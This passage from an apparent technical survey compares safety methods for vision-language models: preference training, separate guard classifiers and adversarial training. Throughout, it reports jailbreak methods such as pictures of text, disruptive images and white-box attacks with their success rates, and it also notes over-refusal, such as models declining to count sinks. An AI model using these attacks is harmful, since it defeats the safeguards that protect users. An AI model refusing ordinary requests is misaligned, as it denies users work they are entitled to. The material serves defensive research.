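| Safety only | PPO | 95.7% |
| Both, with the safety limit | Constrained PPO | 57.9% |

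The first result supports the case for separate labels, because training for helpfulness alone made the model much less safe. In the last result, the constrained model, a compromise between helpfulness and safety, won 77.0% of comparisons on helpfulness, but its safety improved far less than that of the models trained on safety labels alone. Across five test sets, it averaged win rates of 67.6% for safety and 75.3% for helpfulness.

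The claimed 34.2% improvement in safety is based on win rates, which don't measure how many harmful answers remain, so it does not mean that attack success fell by 34.2%. All five test sets consist of safety-related requests, so they provide little evidence about performance on ordinary visual tasks. If GPT-4o did label the training pairs, the same model both set the standard for training and judged the results.

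MM-RLHF improved both safety and general performance in its largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. The average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The model's score rose from 62.3% to 69.3% on a test of reading text in images and from 16.4% to 18.5% on a test of visual mathematics, while some scores on high-resolution, real-world images fell by about a point. The general gains are less surprising given that 93% of the requests in the dataset had nothing to do with safety. The dataset also improved the model's ordinary answers, which could hide any loss of ability caused by the safety examples.

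Smaller models benefited less. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that training reduced unsafe behaviour by at least half, but their averages show this only for the 7B model. The reduction was 28% for a model with half a billion parameters and 17% for InternVL2-1B. Even the 7B model became slightly worse at identifying risks and resisting targeted image attacks. Its biggest improvements came on two tasks from VLGuard, which also supplied some of the training data, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with that kind of request.

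### Where more comparisons stop helping

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL subsets of different sizes. Attack success in this table is the MM-SafetyBench average, and helpfulness is the share of comparisons the model won against GPT-4V when both answers were safe.

| Pairs (approximate) | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
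| 100 | 19.9% | 19.9% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| 5,000 | 4.5% | 10.3% | 42.9% | 48.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 40.9% | 67.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 45.7% | 52.1% |
| 90,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 50.6% | 71.0% |

Most of the safety gain comes from the first 10,000 preference pairs, and almost none comes after 30,000. Helpfulness still improves between 30,000 and 90,000, although the PPO figures vary too much for a precise estimate. A developer who mainly wants fewer harmful answers could therefore stop at about a third of the dataset.

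The results from small subsets weaken the case for preference data. A thousand pairs barely changed the attack success rate, whereas about 3,000 VLGuard examples, mixed with ordinary data, reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks on the same model to zero. The training schedule may partly explain the difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues made a single pass through the data in batches of eight, so 1,000 pairs gave the model only about 125 updates. Comparisons may also teach refusal more slowly than target answers, because they show the model only which of two answers to favour, not exactly what to write.

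Ji and colleagues found a similar plateau in their reward and cost models. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model already picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model picked the safer answer only 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The cost model's accuracy rose to 76.6% with 10,000 pairs and 79.3% with 15,000, but doubling the dataset to 30,000 pairs raised it only to 80.4%. Judging harm evidently takes more examples than judging helpfulness.

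Variety can matter more than quantity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on about 10,000 pairs each time and varied which models had supplied the answers. The suffix attack succeeded 65.4% of the time when all the answers came from the three safest models, 60.8% when they came from the five least safe sources, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve. The model seems to need contrasts between good and bad answers, which are missing when all the answers are good. This is the best evidence here that models learn something from comparisons that they don't learn from examples of correct behaviour, although the study did not train a model on the preferred answers alone.

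### Human labels and model labels

Results conflict on how well a model can replace human judges. For SPA-VL, people checked 530 pairs for each of the three kinds of request and agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of them. In MM-RLHF's test of 170 pairs, GPT-4o chose the answer people preferred only 74% of the time overall and 72% on safety.

Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the pairs were to judge. SPA-VL paired answers from safer and less safe models, then discarded ties and any pair on which GPT-4V contradicted itself. MM-RLHF's answers came from strong models and often differed only in detail. GPT-4o also tended to reward confident answers to questions with no valid answer, such as a geometry problem with missing measurements, whereas human annotators noticed the flaw. Model labels therefore look adequate for teaching a model to avoid plainly harmful answers, but weaker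 for the fine distinctions that are supposed to justify a preference dataset.

Having several models vote helps to filter out errors, but it cannot correct a mistake that the models share. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept a risk category only if at least two of three models chose it, and people agreed with more than 90% of a sample of 300.

Human labelling takes much longer. MM-RLHF's 9,575 image questions with long answers took more than eight minutes each on average, or about 1,280 hours in total. That would cost roughly $13,000 at an assumed wage of $10 an hour, or about $38,000 at $30 an hour, excluding expert review and the other 20,000 requests. Comparing just two answers is faster, but at an assumed two minutes per pair, people would still need about 3,100 hours to label SPA-VL's 93,258 training pairs. GPT-4V needed two queries per pair, or close to 200,000 for the whole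 dataset, which was expensive at the prices of the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report the number of annotators and the time spent on annotation, but not what the annotators earned. A developer who wants to repeat the work cannot use those figures to budget for it or to tell whether the original cost depended on low pay.

Automatic labelling also leaves people with some of the most unpleasant work. Someone inspected all of SPA-VL's images by hand to remove explicit material. The paper's ethics statement covers privacy and copyright, but not the effect on whoever did the inspecting. BeaverTails-V went through several rounds of manual filtering, and its categories include gore, animal abuse and sexual crimes. An expert grading severity has to look at an injury and decide whether it is moderate or severe. A text-only dataset would spare people the images. A model could also screen out the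 worst images first, but people would still see the ones it missed.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues hope to reduce the labour of labelling by having their reward model do some of it. The model learns from the annotators' written explanations, which GPT-4o expands, and writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. On their 170-pair test, it chose the answer people preferred 85% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4o. On the safety pairs it did so only 66% of the time, so for now it would save the least human work on the dataset's safety examples, which are the most distressing to label.

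## The case for a separate safety classifier

A guard model classifies requests and answers without changing the vision-language model, so adding one cannot make that model worse at reading charts or describing photographs. The developer can retrain the guard alone when a new kind of harm appears, and can use the same guard with several models. But the guard has to run on every request, and it will block some harmless ones.

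### Why some researchers would leave the main model alone

An early argument for guards came from a failed attempt at safety fine-tuning. Pi, Han and colleagues (*MLLM-Protector*, 2024) trained LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 image-text pairs. They took harmful requests with harmless answers from the text dataset SafeRLHF and generated images that showed each request's subject or spelled out its keywords. On six kinds of harm from MM-SafetyBench, the success rate of attacks rose after training, from 61.1% to 63.6% for pictures of text and from 61.1% to 65.8% for pictures that combined text with a generated scene. The training also badly damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

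Pi and colleagues attribute this to images having continuous pixel values, whereas text is made from a limited set of tokens. A training set can therefore cover only a tiny part of the images an attacker might create. They also measured the perplexity of harmful and harmless answers. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns an answer a higher probability. Without an image, perplexity was 1.24 for harmless answers and 1.93 for harmful ones. With an image of the subject and its keywords, the order reversed, to 1.99 for harmless answers and 1.60 for harmful ones. They compare images to a foreign language that the model's safety training never covered.

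This cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the much smaller VLGuard dataset did stop attacks that used pictures of text. GPT-4V wrote VLGuard's refusals to suit each image, whereas Pi and colleagues reused answers that a language model had written without seeing an image. Their experiment shows that a large safety dataset can fail, not that fine-tuning cannot work.

Later arguments for guards are mostly about performance and upkeep. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) favors a guard because safety training can reduce a model's creativity, helpfulness and reasoning. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds that fixing each new problem in the main model requires another expensive round of training. Both papers cite earlier studies as evidence for the loss of ability.

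Different services also need different rules. Pi and colleagues give the example of sexual advice, which a medical service should allow and a children's service should not. If each had its own guard, both services could use the same vision-language model.

### A detector and a rewriter

MLLM-Protector, built by Pi and colleagues, checks the vision-language model's answers, not the user's requests. After the model answers as usual, a harm detector scores the answer. The detector is a small language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a choice of words. If the score is acceptable, the user receives the answer unchanged. If not, a second language model, the detoxifier, takes the request and the harmful answer and writes a harmless replacement. The replacement also goes into the conversation history, so later answers build on it.

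The design relies on harmful answers being easier to recognise than to avoid generating. The detector works on the text of the answer, so it does not have to interpret the image. Pi and colleagues added the detoxifier because a stock refusal can fit the conversation badly and annoy the user.

Most of the training data required no new human labels. ChatGPT generated the Safe-Harm-10K dataset, in which every question has one safe and one harmful answer. Pi and colleagues added already labeled pairs from SafeRLHF and some of LLaVA's ordinary training answers, which they marked as harmless so that the detector would not flag normal conversation.

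Average attack success on LLaVA-7B across plain text and three kinds of image fell from 38.0% to 8.1%. For pictures of text, it fell from 61.1% to 6.7%. The main exception was attacks seeking sexual content. When the images combined text and a scene, 42.2% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 53.2%. If the detector misses a kind of harm, the user gets the main model's original answer, because the main model has had no further safety training.

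The detector runs once per answer, while the detoxifier runs only when the detector flags something. An input filter can block a harmful request before the main model uses any compute on it, but an output filter like this one can run only after the model has answered.

### Building a guard step by step

The developer begins with a written policy. Meta's guard, described in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), uses 13 categories of harm from MLCommons, an industry consortium, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and false information about voting. Each category needs a definition that covers images. Under privacy, for instance, any attempt to identify a real person in a photograph makes an answer unsafe, even if the name is wrong.

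The next step is to collect labelled examples. People wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's Llama models wrote both acceptable and harmful answers. A person or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, then labelled each example. The dataset has 22,500 examples for judging requests and 40,034 for judging answers.

Chi and colleagues then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on these examples. Each input contains the policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer. The correct output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. During training they randomly removed categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbering of the others. This discourages the guard from memorising one list and makes it more likely to follow whatever policy it receives.

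A guard's verdict also has a degree of confidence behind it. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. The model assigns a raw number to each possible next word. The guard takes the numbers for "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

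$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 1, the score is 0.73. Calvi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, so the guard would flag this content, but with a threshold of 0.8 it would let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content. A developer can therefore change the balance between missed harmful content and blocked harmless content without retraining.

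On Meta's test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 62.3% of harmful requests (its recall) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). It did much better on answers, with a recall of 91.6% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. Requests are harder to judge because an image can leave their meaning unclear. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, and they recommend judging the answer in such cases.

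GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did worse when given the same policy, flagging 48.5% of harmless requests and 24.3% of harmless answers. It sometimes refused to classify an example, and Chi and colleagues counted those refusals as "unsafe", which may explain part of these rates.

### False positives when harmful requests are rare

A false positive rate of 1.6% can still mean that most of what a guard blocks is harmless. The share of blocked items that are really harmful is called precision. It depends on the recall $r$, the false positive rate $f$ and the share $p$ of all items that are harmful:

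$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Llama Guard 3 Vision's precision on answers was 96.1%, which implies that about 30% of the answers in the test set were harmful. On a public service the share would normally be far lower. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to a million answers, with four assumed levels of harm:

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Precision |
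|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 274,800 | 11,200 | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9,160 | 15,840 | 36.6% |
| 0.1% | 916 | 15,984 | 5.4% |
| 0.01% | 92 | 15,998 | 0.6% |

If one answer in a thousand is harmful, the guard blocks about 17 harmless answers for each harmful one. If it judged requests instead, it would block about 83 harmless requests for each harmful one. With harmful answers this rare and recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the blocked answers to be harmful.

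These figures may be too pessimistic, because a test set usually contains more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. They still weaken the claim that a guard preserves the main model's abilities. The model's benchmark scores stay the same, but users don't get the model's answer when the guard blocks a harmless question.

Most guard papers report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $r$ as $2Pr/(P+r)$. Since precision depends on the mix of examples in the test, two guards with the same F1 can refuse very different amounts of real traffic. A developer choosing between guards also needs the false positive rate.

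### How much labelled data a guard needs

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety classifier built with one of the smallest datasets. It classifies single images, not conversations. People gave each image a safety rating and a category. Most of the source images came from a psychology database of morally charged pictures, and the researchers added web images until every category had at least 100.

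The dataset has 5,466 samples, 4,571 of them for training, but not every sample is a separate human judgment. The default policy is used in 3,242 samples, and the rest use altered versions of it. For example, if annotators marked an image unsafe because it shows weapons, the researchers could add a copy of the sample with a policy that allows weapons and the label "safe". One human decision then provides two training examples, and the guard learns to follow the policy. A model wrote the explanations for the labels.

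On its own test images, the 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard reached 90.8% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe images. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which was trained to judge conversations rather than images alone, flagged only 0.6% of the unsafe images in the same test. A developer can reuse a guard with many models, but it may not work well on tasks it wasn't trained for.

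GuardReasoner-VL, the guard built by Liu and colleagues, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Its 123,096 training samples came from existing labeled datasets. About half are text alone, 46,030 pair text with an image and 13,267 are images alone. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sample with its correct label and had it write the reasoning, which came to 631,795 steps. They then trained the guard by reinforcement learning on 12,000 harder samples, including cases it had got wrong in all four attempts and some that joined two such cases.

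The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 79.1% F1 on detecting harmful requests, compared with 48.0% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. It scored lower when trained without the written reasoning. Training on images alone made the guard worse at judging text, so a developer who wants one guard for images and text has to collect training data for both.

Yu and colleagues made this balance the main aim of ProGuard's dataset, which has between 28,000 and 30,000 samples each of text, images and text-image pairs. The table compares the size and origin of these datasets:

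| Guard | Samples | Where the labels and explanations came from |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 5,466 | People rated the images; a model wrote explanations |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 62,534 | People and Llama 3.1 405B |
| ProGuard | About 87,000 | Existing safety labels; three models voted on categories |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 123,096 | Existing labels; GPT-4o wrote the reasoning |
| OmniGuard | Over 210,000 | Existing labels; three models wrote explanations |
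| Shieldstral | About 54.1 million | Existing labels, with further samples written by models |

A sample means something different in each row. In Shieldstral's data, a sample is one question about one piece of content, and the same content appears many times with different questions. So the 54.1 million samples represent far fewer human judgments, though still many more than LlavaGuard's.

Shieldstral averaged 83.8% F1 on three image tests, ahead of OmniGuard's 77.6%. But on the test made from LlavaGuard's images, LlavaGuard-7B had the highest score, 81.4%. A few thousand carefully labeled examples can apparently match or beat millions of samples when the policy and the kind of image are fixed in advance. The larger dataset is more useful to a developer who needs one guard for many policies.

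### Merging datasets with different categories

Public safety datasets use incompatible categories of harm. One may label a message as hate speech, another may label the same message as toxic, and a third may mark it only as unsafe. An ordinary classifier needs one list of categories, so a developer combining these datasets would have to relabel the data or discard the finer distinctions.

Calvi and colleagues avoid this by turning every label into yes-or-no questions. If a dataset labels a message as violence against children, the answer is "yes" to three questions: is the message unsafe, does it promote violence, and does it promote violence towards children? If the message contains no sexual content, the answer to a question about that is "no". A dataset with only safe and unsafe labels can be used to answer only the first question. Both kinds of data can train the same model, because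 the model doesn't have to choose from a list of labels.

Datasets also differ in how serious something must be before it counts as harmful. Each sample therefore includes an instruction that sets how strict to be, which is strict for data on adversarial prompts and lenient for data on the quality of ordinary answers. Similar messages can then have different labels in different datasets without contradiction.

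Of the 54.1 million samples, 45.2 million come from existing text datasets. A language model produced another 4.4 million by rewriting harmless text to violate one category but not a neighbouring one. For each rewritten text, the guard is trained to answer "yes" to a question about one category and "no" to a question about the other. This teaches it to apply a specific rule instead of reacting to anything that looks unsafe.

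Calvi and colleagues tested this on categories they had designed separately from the training categories. Before safety training, the model flagged nothing. Training on existing datasets raised its F1 to 61.1%, and adding the rewritten text raised it to 84.4%. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, which scored 83.9%. In SPA-VL's preference training, however, LoRA had lost much of the benefit. The finished guard, which merges several trained versions, scored 91.3% on the final test. A text-only guard with 20 billion parameters scored 94.1%, but it writes a long chain of reasoning first.

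The image data is more limited. About 4.5 million samples include images, and Calvi and colleagues took many of the safe ones from ordinary image-recognition datasets. They label a sample with both an image and text unsafe if either part is unsafe. This rule is easy to apply, but it wrongly labels a sample safe when a harmless question becomes dangerous because of a harmless-looking image. PRISM found that such combinations mattered most in safety training for the main model. Two of the three tests behind the 83.8% average contain only images, so the score is weak evidence that the guard can recognise these combinations.

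A fixed list of categories also leaves out new kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard to detect these gaps. During training, they randomly deleted categories from the policy and rewarded the guard for identifying examples that fitted none of the remaining ones and for suggesting a suitable name for the missing category. They report that this improved detection of risks outside the list by 52.6%. A person would still have to decide whether a new category belongs in the policy.

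### Video and audio

Video and audio add harms that no single frame or transcript contains. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that a video can show how to assemble a dangerous device through a series of harmless-looking steps. Transcribing speech removes a hostile tone and any background noise. The researchers trained a guard model on 181,000 samples of text, images, video and audio, with reasoning written by larger models.

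The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 92.4% F1 on harmful requests with images, 81.2% on video and 86.0% on audio. Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter successor to Llama Guard 3 Vision, scored 38.8% on images and 52.7% on video in the same tests. There were no audio results for it. The comparison favours the new guard because some of its training data came from VLGuard, LlavaGuard and UnsafeBench, which also supplied all three image-only tests.

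The audio average combines very different scores. The guard scored 100% on one set of harmful instructions, but a general model without this training scored 99.8%. On MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech, the guard scored only 45.4%.

OmniGuard covers the same four kinds of input. In an example from Zhu, Wen and colleagues, a user writes "I want to fly" and attaches a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest suicidal intent. For each input, OmniGuard gives a verdict, the categories violated and a written explanation. It was trained to write these explanations using examples from larger models. One of its audio tests uses written prompts converted to synthetic speech, so it checks whether OmniGuard can recognize the meaning of spoken words, but probably not whether it can detect how a person says them.

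### Guards with few labels or none

A vision-language model may already distinguish safe from unsafe inputs internally, even if it does not act on the difference. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang et al., 2024) uses this to build a classifier from 20 examples per label, or 40 for the two labels "safe" and "unsafe".

Mitra and colleagues run the safe and unsafe examples through the model without changing its weights and record the output of each attention head. Attention heads are the many small components that combine information from different parts of the input. For each head, they average the outputs for the safe examples and, separately, for the unsafe ones. The head classifies a new input by which average its output resembles more. They keep the 20 heads that classify the examples best, and these decide by majority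 vote.

On VLGuard, this method classified 96.0% of inputs correctly with Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 87.7% after LoRA fine-tuning. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the figures were 94.3% and 90.0%. When asked directly, the unmodified Qwen model was right only 26.9% of the time, which suggests that it had the information but could not use it to answer. Accuracy alone does not give the false positive rate. If the 4% error rate with Qwen were the same for safe and unsafe inputs, the classifier would wrongly flag about 40,000 of every million harmless requests.

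*Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeCLIP, a method that needs no labelled images. It relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders that give an image and a matching description similar vectors. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder but discard the vector that summarises the whole picture. SafeCLIP compares that vector with the vectors for written descriptions of toxic content and flags the image if they match.

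SafeCLIP had a defence success rate of 66.9%, a false positive rate of 3.2% and an overhead of 7.2%. Zhao and colleagues compare these figures with 52.9%, 10.7% and 210% for earlier methods. A developer with no labelled data could use SafeCLIP as a first filter. But about a third of the attacks still worked, and because SafeCLIP matches images to descriptions, it is poorly suited to catching a harmful question paired with a harmless picture.

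### Delay, compute and refused traffic

The relative increase in compute from adding a guard depends on its size compared with the main model, because the compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter guard that processes the same tokens as the main model adds about 43% to the compute of a 7-billion-parameter model, but only about 4% to that of a 70-billion-parameter model. The relative increase is largest for the small open models used in most of this research. Whether a guard uses more compute than safety training over a model's lifetime also depends on how many requests the model receives.

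Delay depends heavily on how many tokens the guard generates. Shieldstral generates one per judgment. The 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL generates about 208, which would take roughly two seconds at an assumed 100 tokens per second. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that generates about 180 tokens, but its F1 was 77.2%, down from 78.3%. They still list the number of tokens as a limitation.

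A smaller safety classifier may lose little accuracy. Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard's half-billion-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of 88.7%, about two points below the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per sample on one A100 processor, while the larger one takes about a third of a second. At 0.075 seconds per image, one processor could check a million images in about 21 hours.

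The most useful figures on refused traffic come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers added a 23.7% overhead to running the model. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The researchers had reduced the overhead by switching the classifiers' base model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

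The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses two stages. A linear probe, which computes little more than a weighted sum of the main model's internal signals, monitors every exchange. A larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only the exchanges that the probe flags. This saves computation because most exchanges are harmless and need only the probe. For example, if running the classifier on every exchange would add 20% to the computation, running it on 5% of them would add only 1%.

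The new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Some of those refusals may be correct, so at most 0.05% of traffic is refused by mistake. At its false positive rate for answers, Llama Guard 3 Vision would wrongly block about 16,000 in a million, although that rate comes from a test set, not real use.

Anthropic reports a compute overhead of 3.5% for the new system, but measures it relative to the previous generation of classifiers, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%. If it means that the new classifiers use 3.5% as much compute as the earlier ones, and those added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new ones add less than 1%.

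Both refusal rates are averages over general traffic, with no separate figure for requests that contain images. They show that a well-funded developer can build guards that rarely interrupt ordinary users of a chat service. A guard for images may not do as well, because a request can be ambiguous when its meaning depends on a picture.

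## The case for adversarial training

A guard or a fine-tuned model can score well on a fixed test set and still fail against someone who keeps altering the input until it works. Supporters of adversarial training therefore put little weight on refusal rates from fixed tests. They want the developer to search during training, as an attacker would, for inputs that break the current model, and to train on those. The main objection is that this takes a lot of computing, because the developer has to repeat the search at every update.

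VLGuard shows why supporters of adversarial training distrust fixed tests. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked the two LLaVA-1.5 models that Zong and colleagues had fine-tuned on VLGuard. FigStep's pictures of text, which anyone can make without access to the model, succeeded against the 7B model 2% of the time. The paper also tried white-box attacks, which are computed from the model's own weights. Disruptive images succeeded against the 7B model 88% of the time, up from 75% before VLGuard training, and disruptive strings of text 79%, up from 62%. The 13B model gained some protection, with the success rate falling from 59% to 36% for images and from 64% to 26% for text. FigStep never succeeded against the 13B model, so the fixed test did not reveal that white-box attacks still worked.

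### Training on the worst input

Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowers the loss on examples the developer collected beforehand. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,q,a)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; -\log p_\theta(a \mid v+\delta,\, q) \Big]$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $v$ for the image, $q$ for the harmful request and $a$ for the safe answer. The new symbol $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes the developer allows. The inner maximum selects the change that makes the safe answer least likely. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the safe answer likely despite that change. If $S$ allowed no change, the formula would reduce to ordinary safety fine-tuning.

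For images, $S$ usually limits how far each colour value may move. A common limit is 8/255, about 3% of the full range, which a person would barely notice. The objective also covers text if $\delta$ is a string added to the request. Text is harder to search because the search can swap one word for another but cannot change a word slightly, as it can a colour value.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates the solution by starting from a random change to the input and improving it in small steps, using the gradient of the loss. A model can therefore resist the search its developer used and still fail against a stronger search.

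### The compute multiple

Each step of the search takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass to find the direction of the next step. An ordinary update also takes one forward and one backward pass, so a search of $K$ steps followed by an update takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as the update alone. That is about 11 times as much for $K = 10$ and 41 times as much for $K = 40$. LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning took about 160 processor-hours, so running that whole stage with a 40-step search on every example would take about 6,560.

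Developers also mix in ordinary examples, which need no search. If every update contains one harmful batch and one ordinary batch that take equal compute per pass, the compute multiple for $K = 40$ is $(40+2)/2$, or 21. But searching over images increases the compute for each pass, because one image takes up 576 positions in LLaVA's input.

The multiple applies only to updates that use a search, so a developer can keep the total low by making few of them. Searching over a shorter input or confining the search to a small component, such as the image encoder, also lowers the total.

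### SafeMLLM

Yin and colleagues designed SafeMLLM for the demanding case in which the developer publishes the trained weights and the attacker uses them. They add two blocks of artificial vectors, each eight tokens long, to the backbone's input instead of altering an image. One block comes before the request, where an image would normally go, and the other comes after it, where an attacker would add text. The search for attacks adjusts these vectors directly, so it doesn't need to run the image encoder or try individual words.

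For each harmful question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a refusal $r$ and the opening of a compliant answer $c$. It never had to write the harmful answer itself. With the two blocks $P_h$ and $P_t$ held fixed, training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid P_h, q, P_t) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid P_h, q, P_t)}{p_\theta(c \mid P_h, q, P_t)} \right)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely. The second, contrastive term falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant opening, much as the DPO loss does for a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Before weighting, the contrastive term is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and 0.05 when the refusal is 20 times as likely. Yin and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. The search for the worst input uses the same formula with $r$ and $c$ swapped.

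Some models need both terms of the training objective. A model trained with the contrastive term alone could satisfy the objective while making both answers improbable, and it often produced strings of meaningless words. Without the contrastive term, disruptive images succeeded 23% of the time on MiniGPT-4-13B and 18% on InstructBLIP-13B, compared with 0% when both terms were used. On LLaVA-13B, the rate was 0% with or without the contrastive term, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its backbone's earlier safety training.

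A separate utility loss, the ordinary supervised loss on harmless questions about images, keeps the model useful. When Yin and colleagues left it out, MiniGPT-4-13B's answers to 100 ordinary questions scored 2.10 out of 10 instead of 6.81, largely because the model refused so many. Models trained without it could refuse even to count the sinks in a bathroom, citing safety and well-being. LLaVA-13B lost only 0.16 points when the utility loss was left out.

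Training used only 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless image-question pairs from LLaVA's training data. Each run made 250 updates with a 40-step search and LoRA, and took around four hours on one A100. That is more than twice as long as VLGuard's post-hoc training, but only about 2% of the 208 processor-hours used to train LLaVA-1.5. Much of the time saved comes from searching over artificial vectors, which are a shorter input than real images. On LLaVA-13B, one round of search and update took 39 seconds with the vectors and 264 seconds when Yin and colleagues searched over real images, or 2.7 hours and 18.3 hours over 250 updates. The image search gave no better protection.

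The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. CAT applies adversarial training to the backbone using text alone, before the developer connects the image encoder.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Original | VLGuard | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive image, aimed at compliance | 75% | 88% | 9% | 6% |
| Disruptive image, aimed at toxic text | 42.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Disruptive string of text | 62% | 79% | 3% | 0% |
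| Automatically reworded request | 89% | 81% | 27% | 1% |
| FigStep | 40% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 21.6% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| MM-Vet score (higher is better) | 32.2 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 32.5 |

Text-only adversarial training provided most of the protection against disruptive images on this model. Across all six models that Yin and colleagues tested, it was less effective against the compliance-seeking image, which still succeeded 19.8% of the time after CAT, compared with 1.5% after SafeMLLM. The zeros are somewhat uncertain because each row is based on between 40 and 162 requests. An attack with a true success rate of 5% would fail on all 50 FigStep questions about one time in thirteen.

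After SafeMLLM training, five of the six models had higher total scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 questions covering several visual skills. The total for the sixth, InstructBLIP-7B, fell only from 29.8 to 29.1, but its score for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5, while its knowledge score rose from 17.5 to 24.8. MiniGPT-4-13B's text-reading score also fell, from 14.2 to 9.3, although its total rose. The LLaVA models showed no such loss. A developer whose users upload documents would want to check text reading separately.

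### ProEAT, later E²AT

Yin and colleagues say they were the first to use adversarial training against jailbreaks of multimodal models. The ProEAT paper makes the same claim for its method, later renamed E²AT. *Robust CLIP* (2024) had already applied adversarial training to the image encoders of these models, so either claim can be true only of training that goes beyond the encoder.

ProEAT concentrates on the projector, which is far smaller than the backbone. The developer searches for a small change to an image that moves the projector's output as far as possible, then trains the projector to undo the movement:

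$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\delta \in S} \; \big\| F_\phi(v+\delta) - F_\phi(v) \big\|_2^2$$

$F_\phi(v)$ is the output for image $v$, and $\phi$ are the projector's weights. This objective requires no safety labels. A useless projector that gives the same output for every image would satisfy it, so the model also needs training on ordinary questions whose answers depend on the image.

A second stage trains the projector and the backbone together. The developers pair about 500 harmful questions from AdvBench with altered ImageNet photographs, add a string of text found by search, and train the model to refuse. They also train on ordinary data, using LLaVA's set of 80,000 instructions for two of the models and a set of 695,000 examples for the third.

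A fixed balance between the two kinds of data could favour one of them too much as training proceeds. ProEAT instead keeps a moving average of each loss, $M_{\text{normal}}$ and $M_{\text{adv}}$, and weights each loss by its share of the total:

$$W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{adv}}}, \qquad W_{\text{normal}} = 1 - W_{\text{adv}}$$

If the adversarial loss averages 3 and the ordinary loss 1, the adversarial examples get 75% of the weight. Once the model resists the attacks and the adversarial loss falls to 0.5, their weight drops to 33%, and training shifts towards ordinary ability. Another term in the loss keeps the model close to a reference copy.

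The developers ran the training on one or more A800 processors and describe the added computing as comparable to that of existing methods. They tested three models on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of text and image attacks, and on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation about images. They also tested each model with adversarial training applied to the image encoder alone, following *Robust CLIP*:

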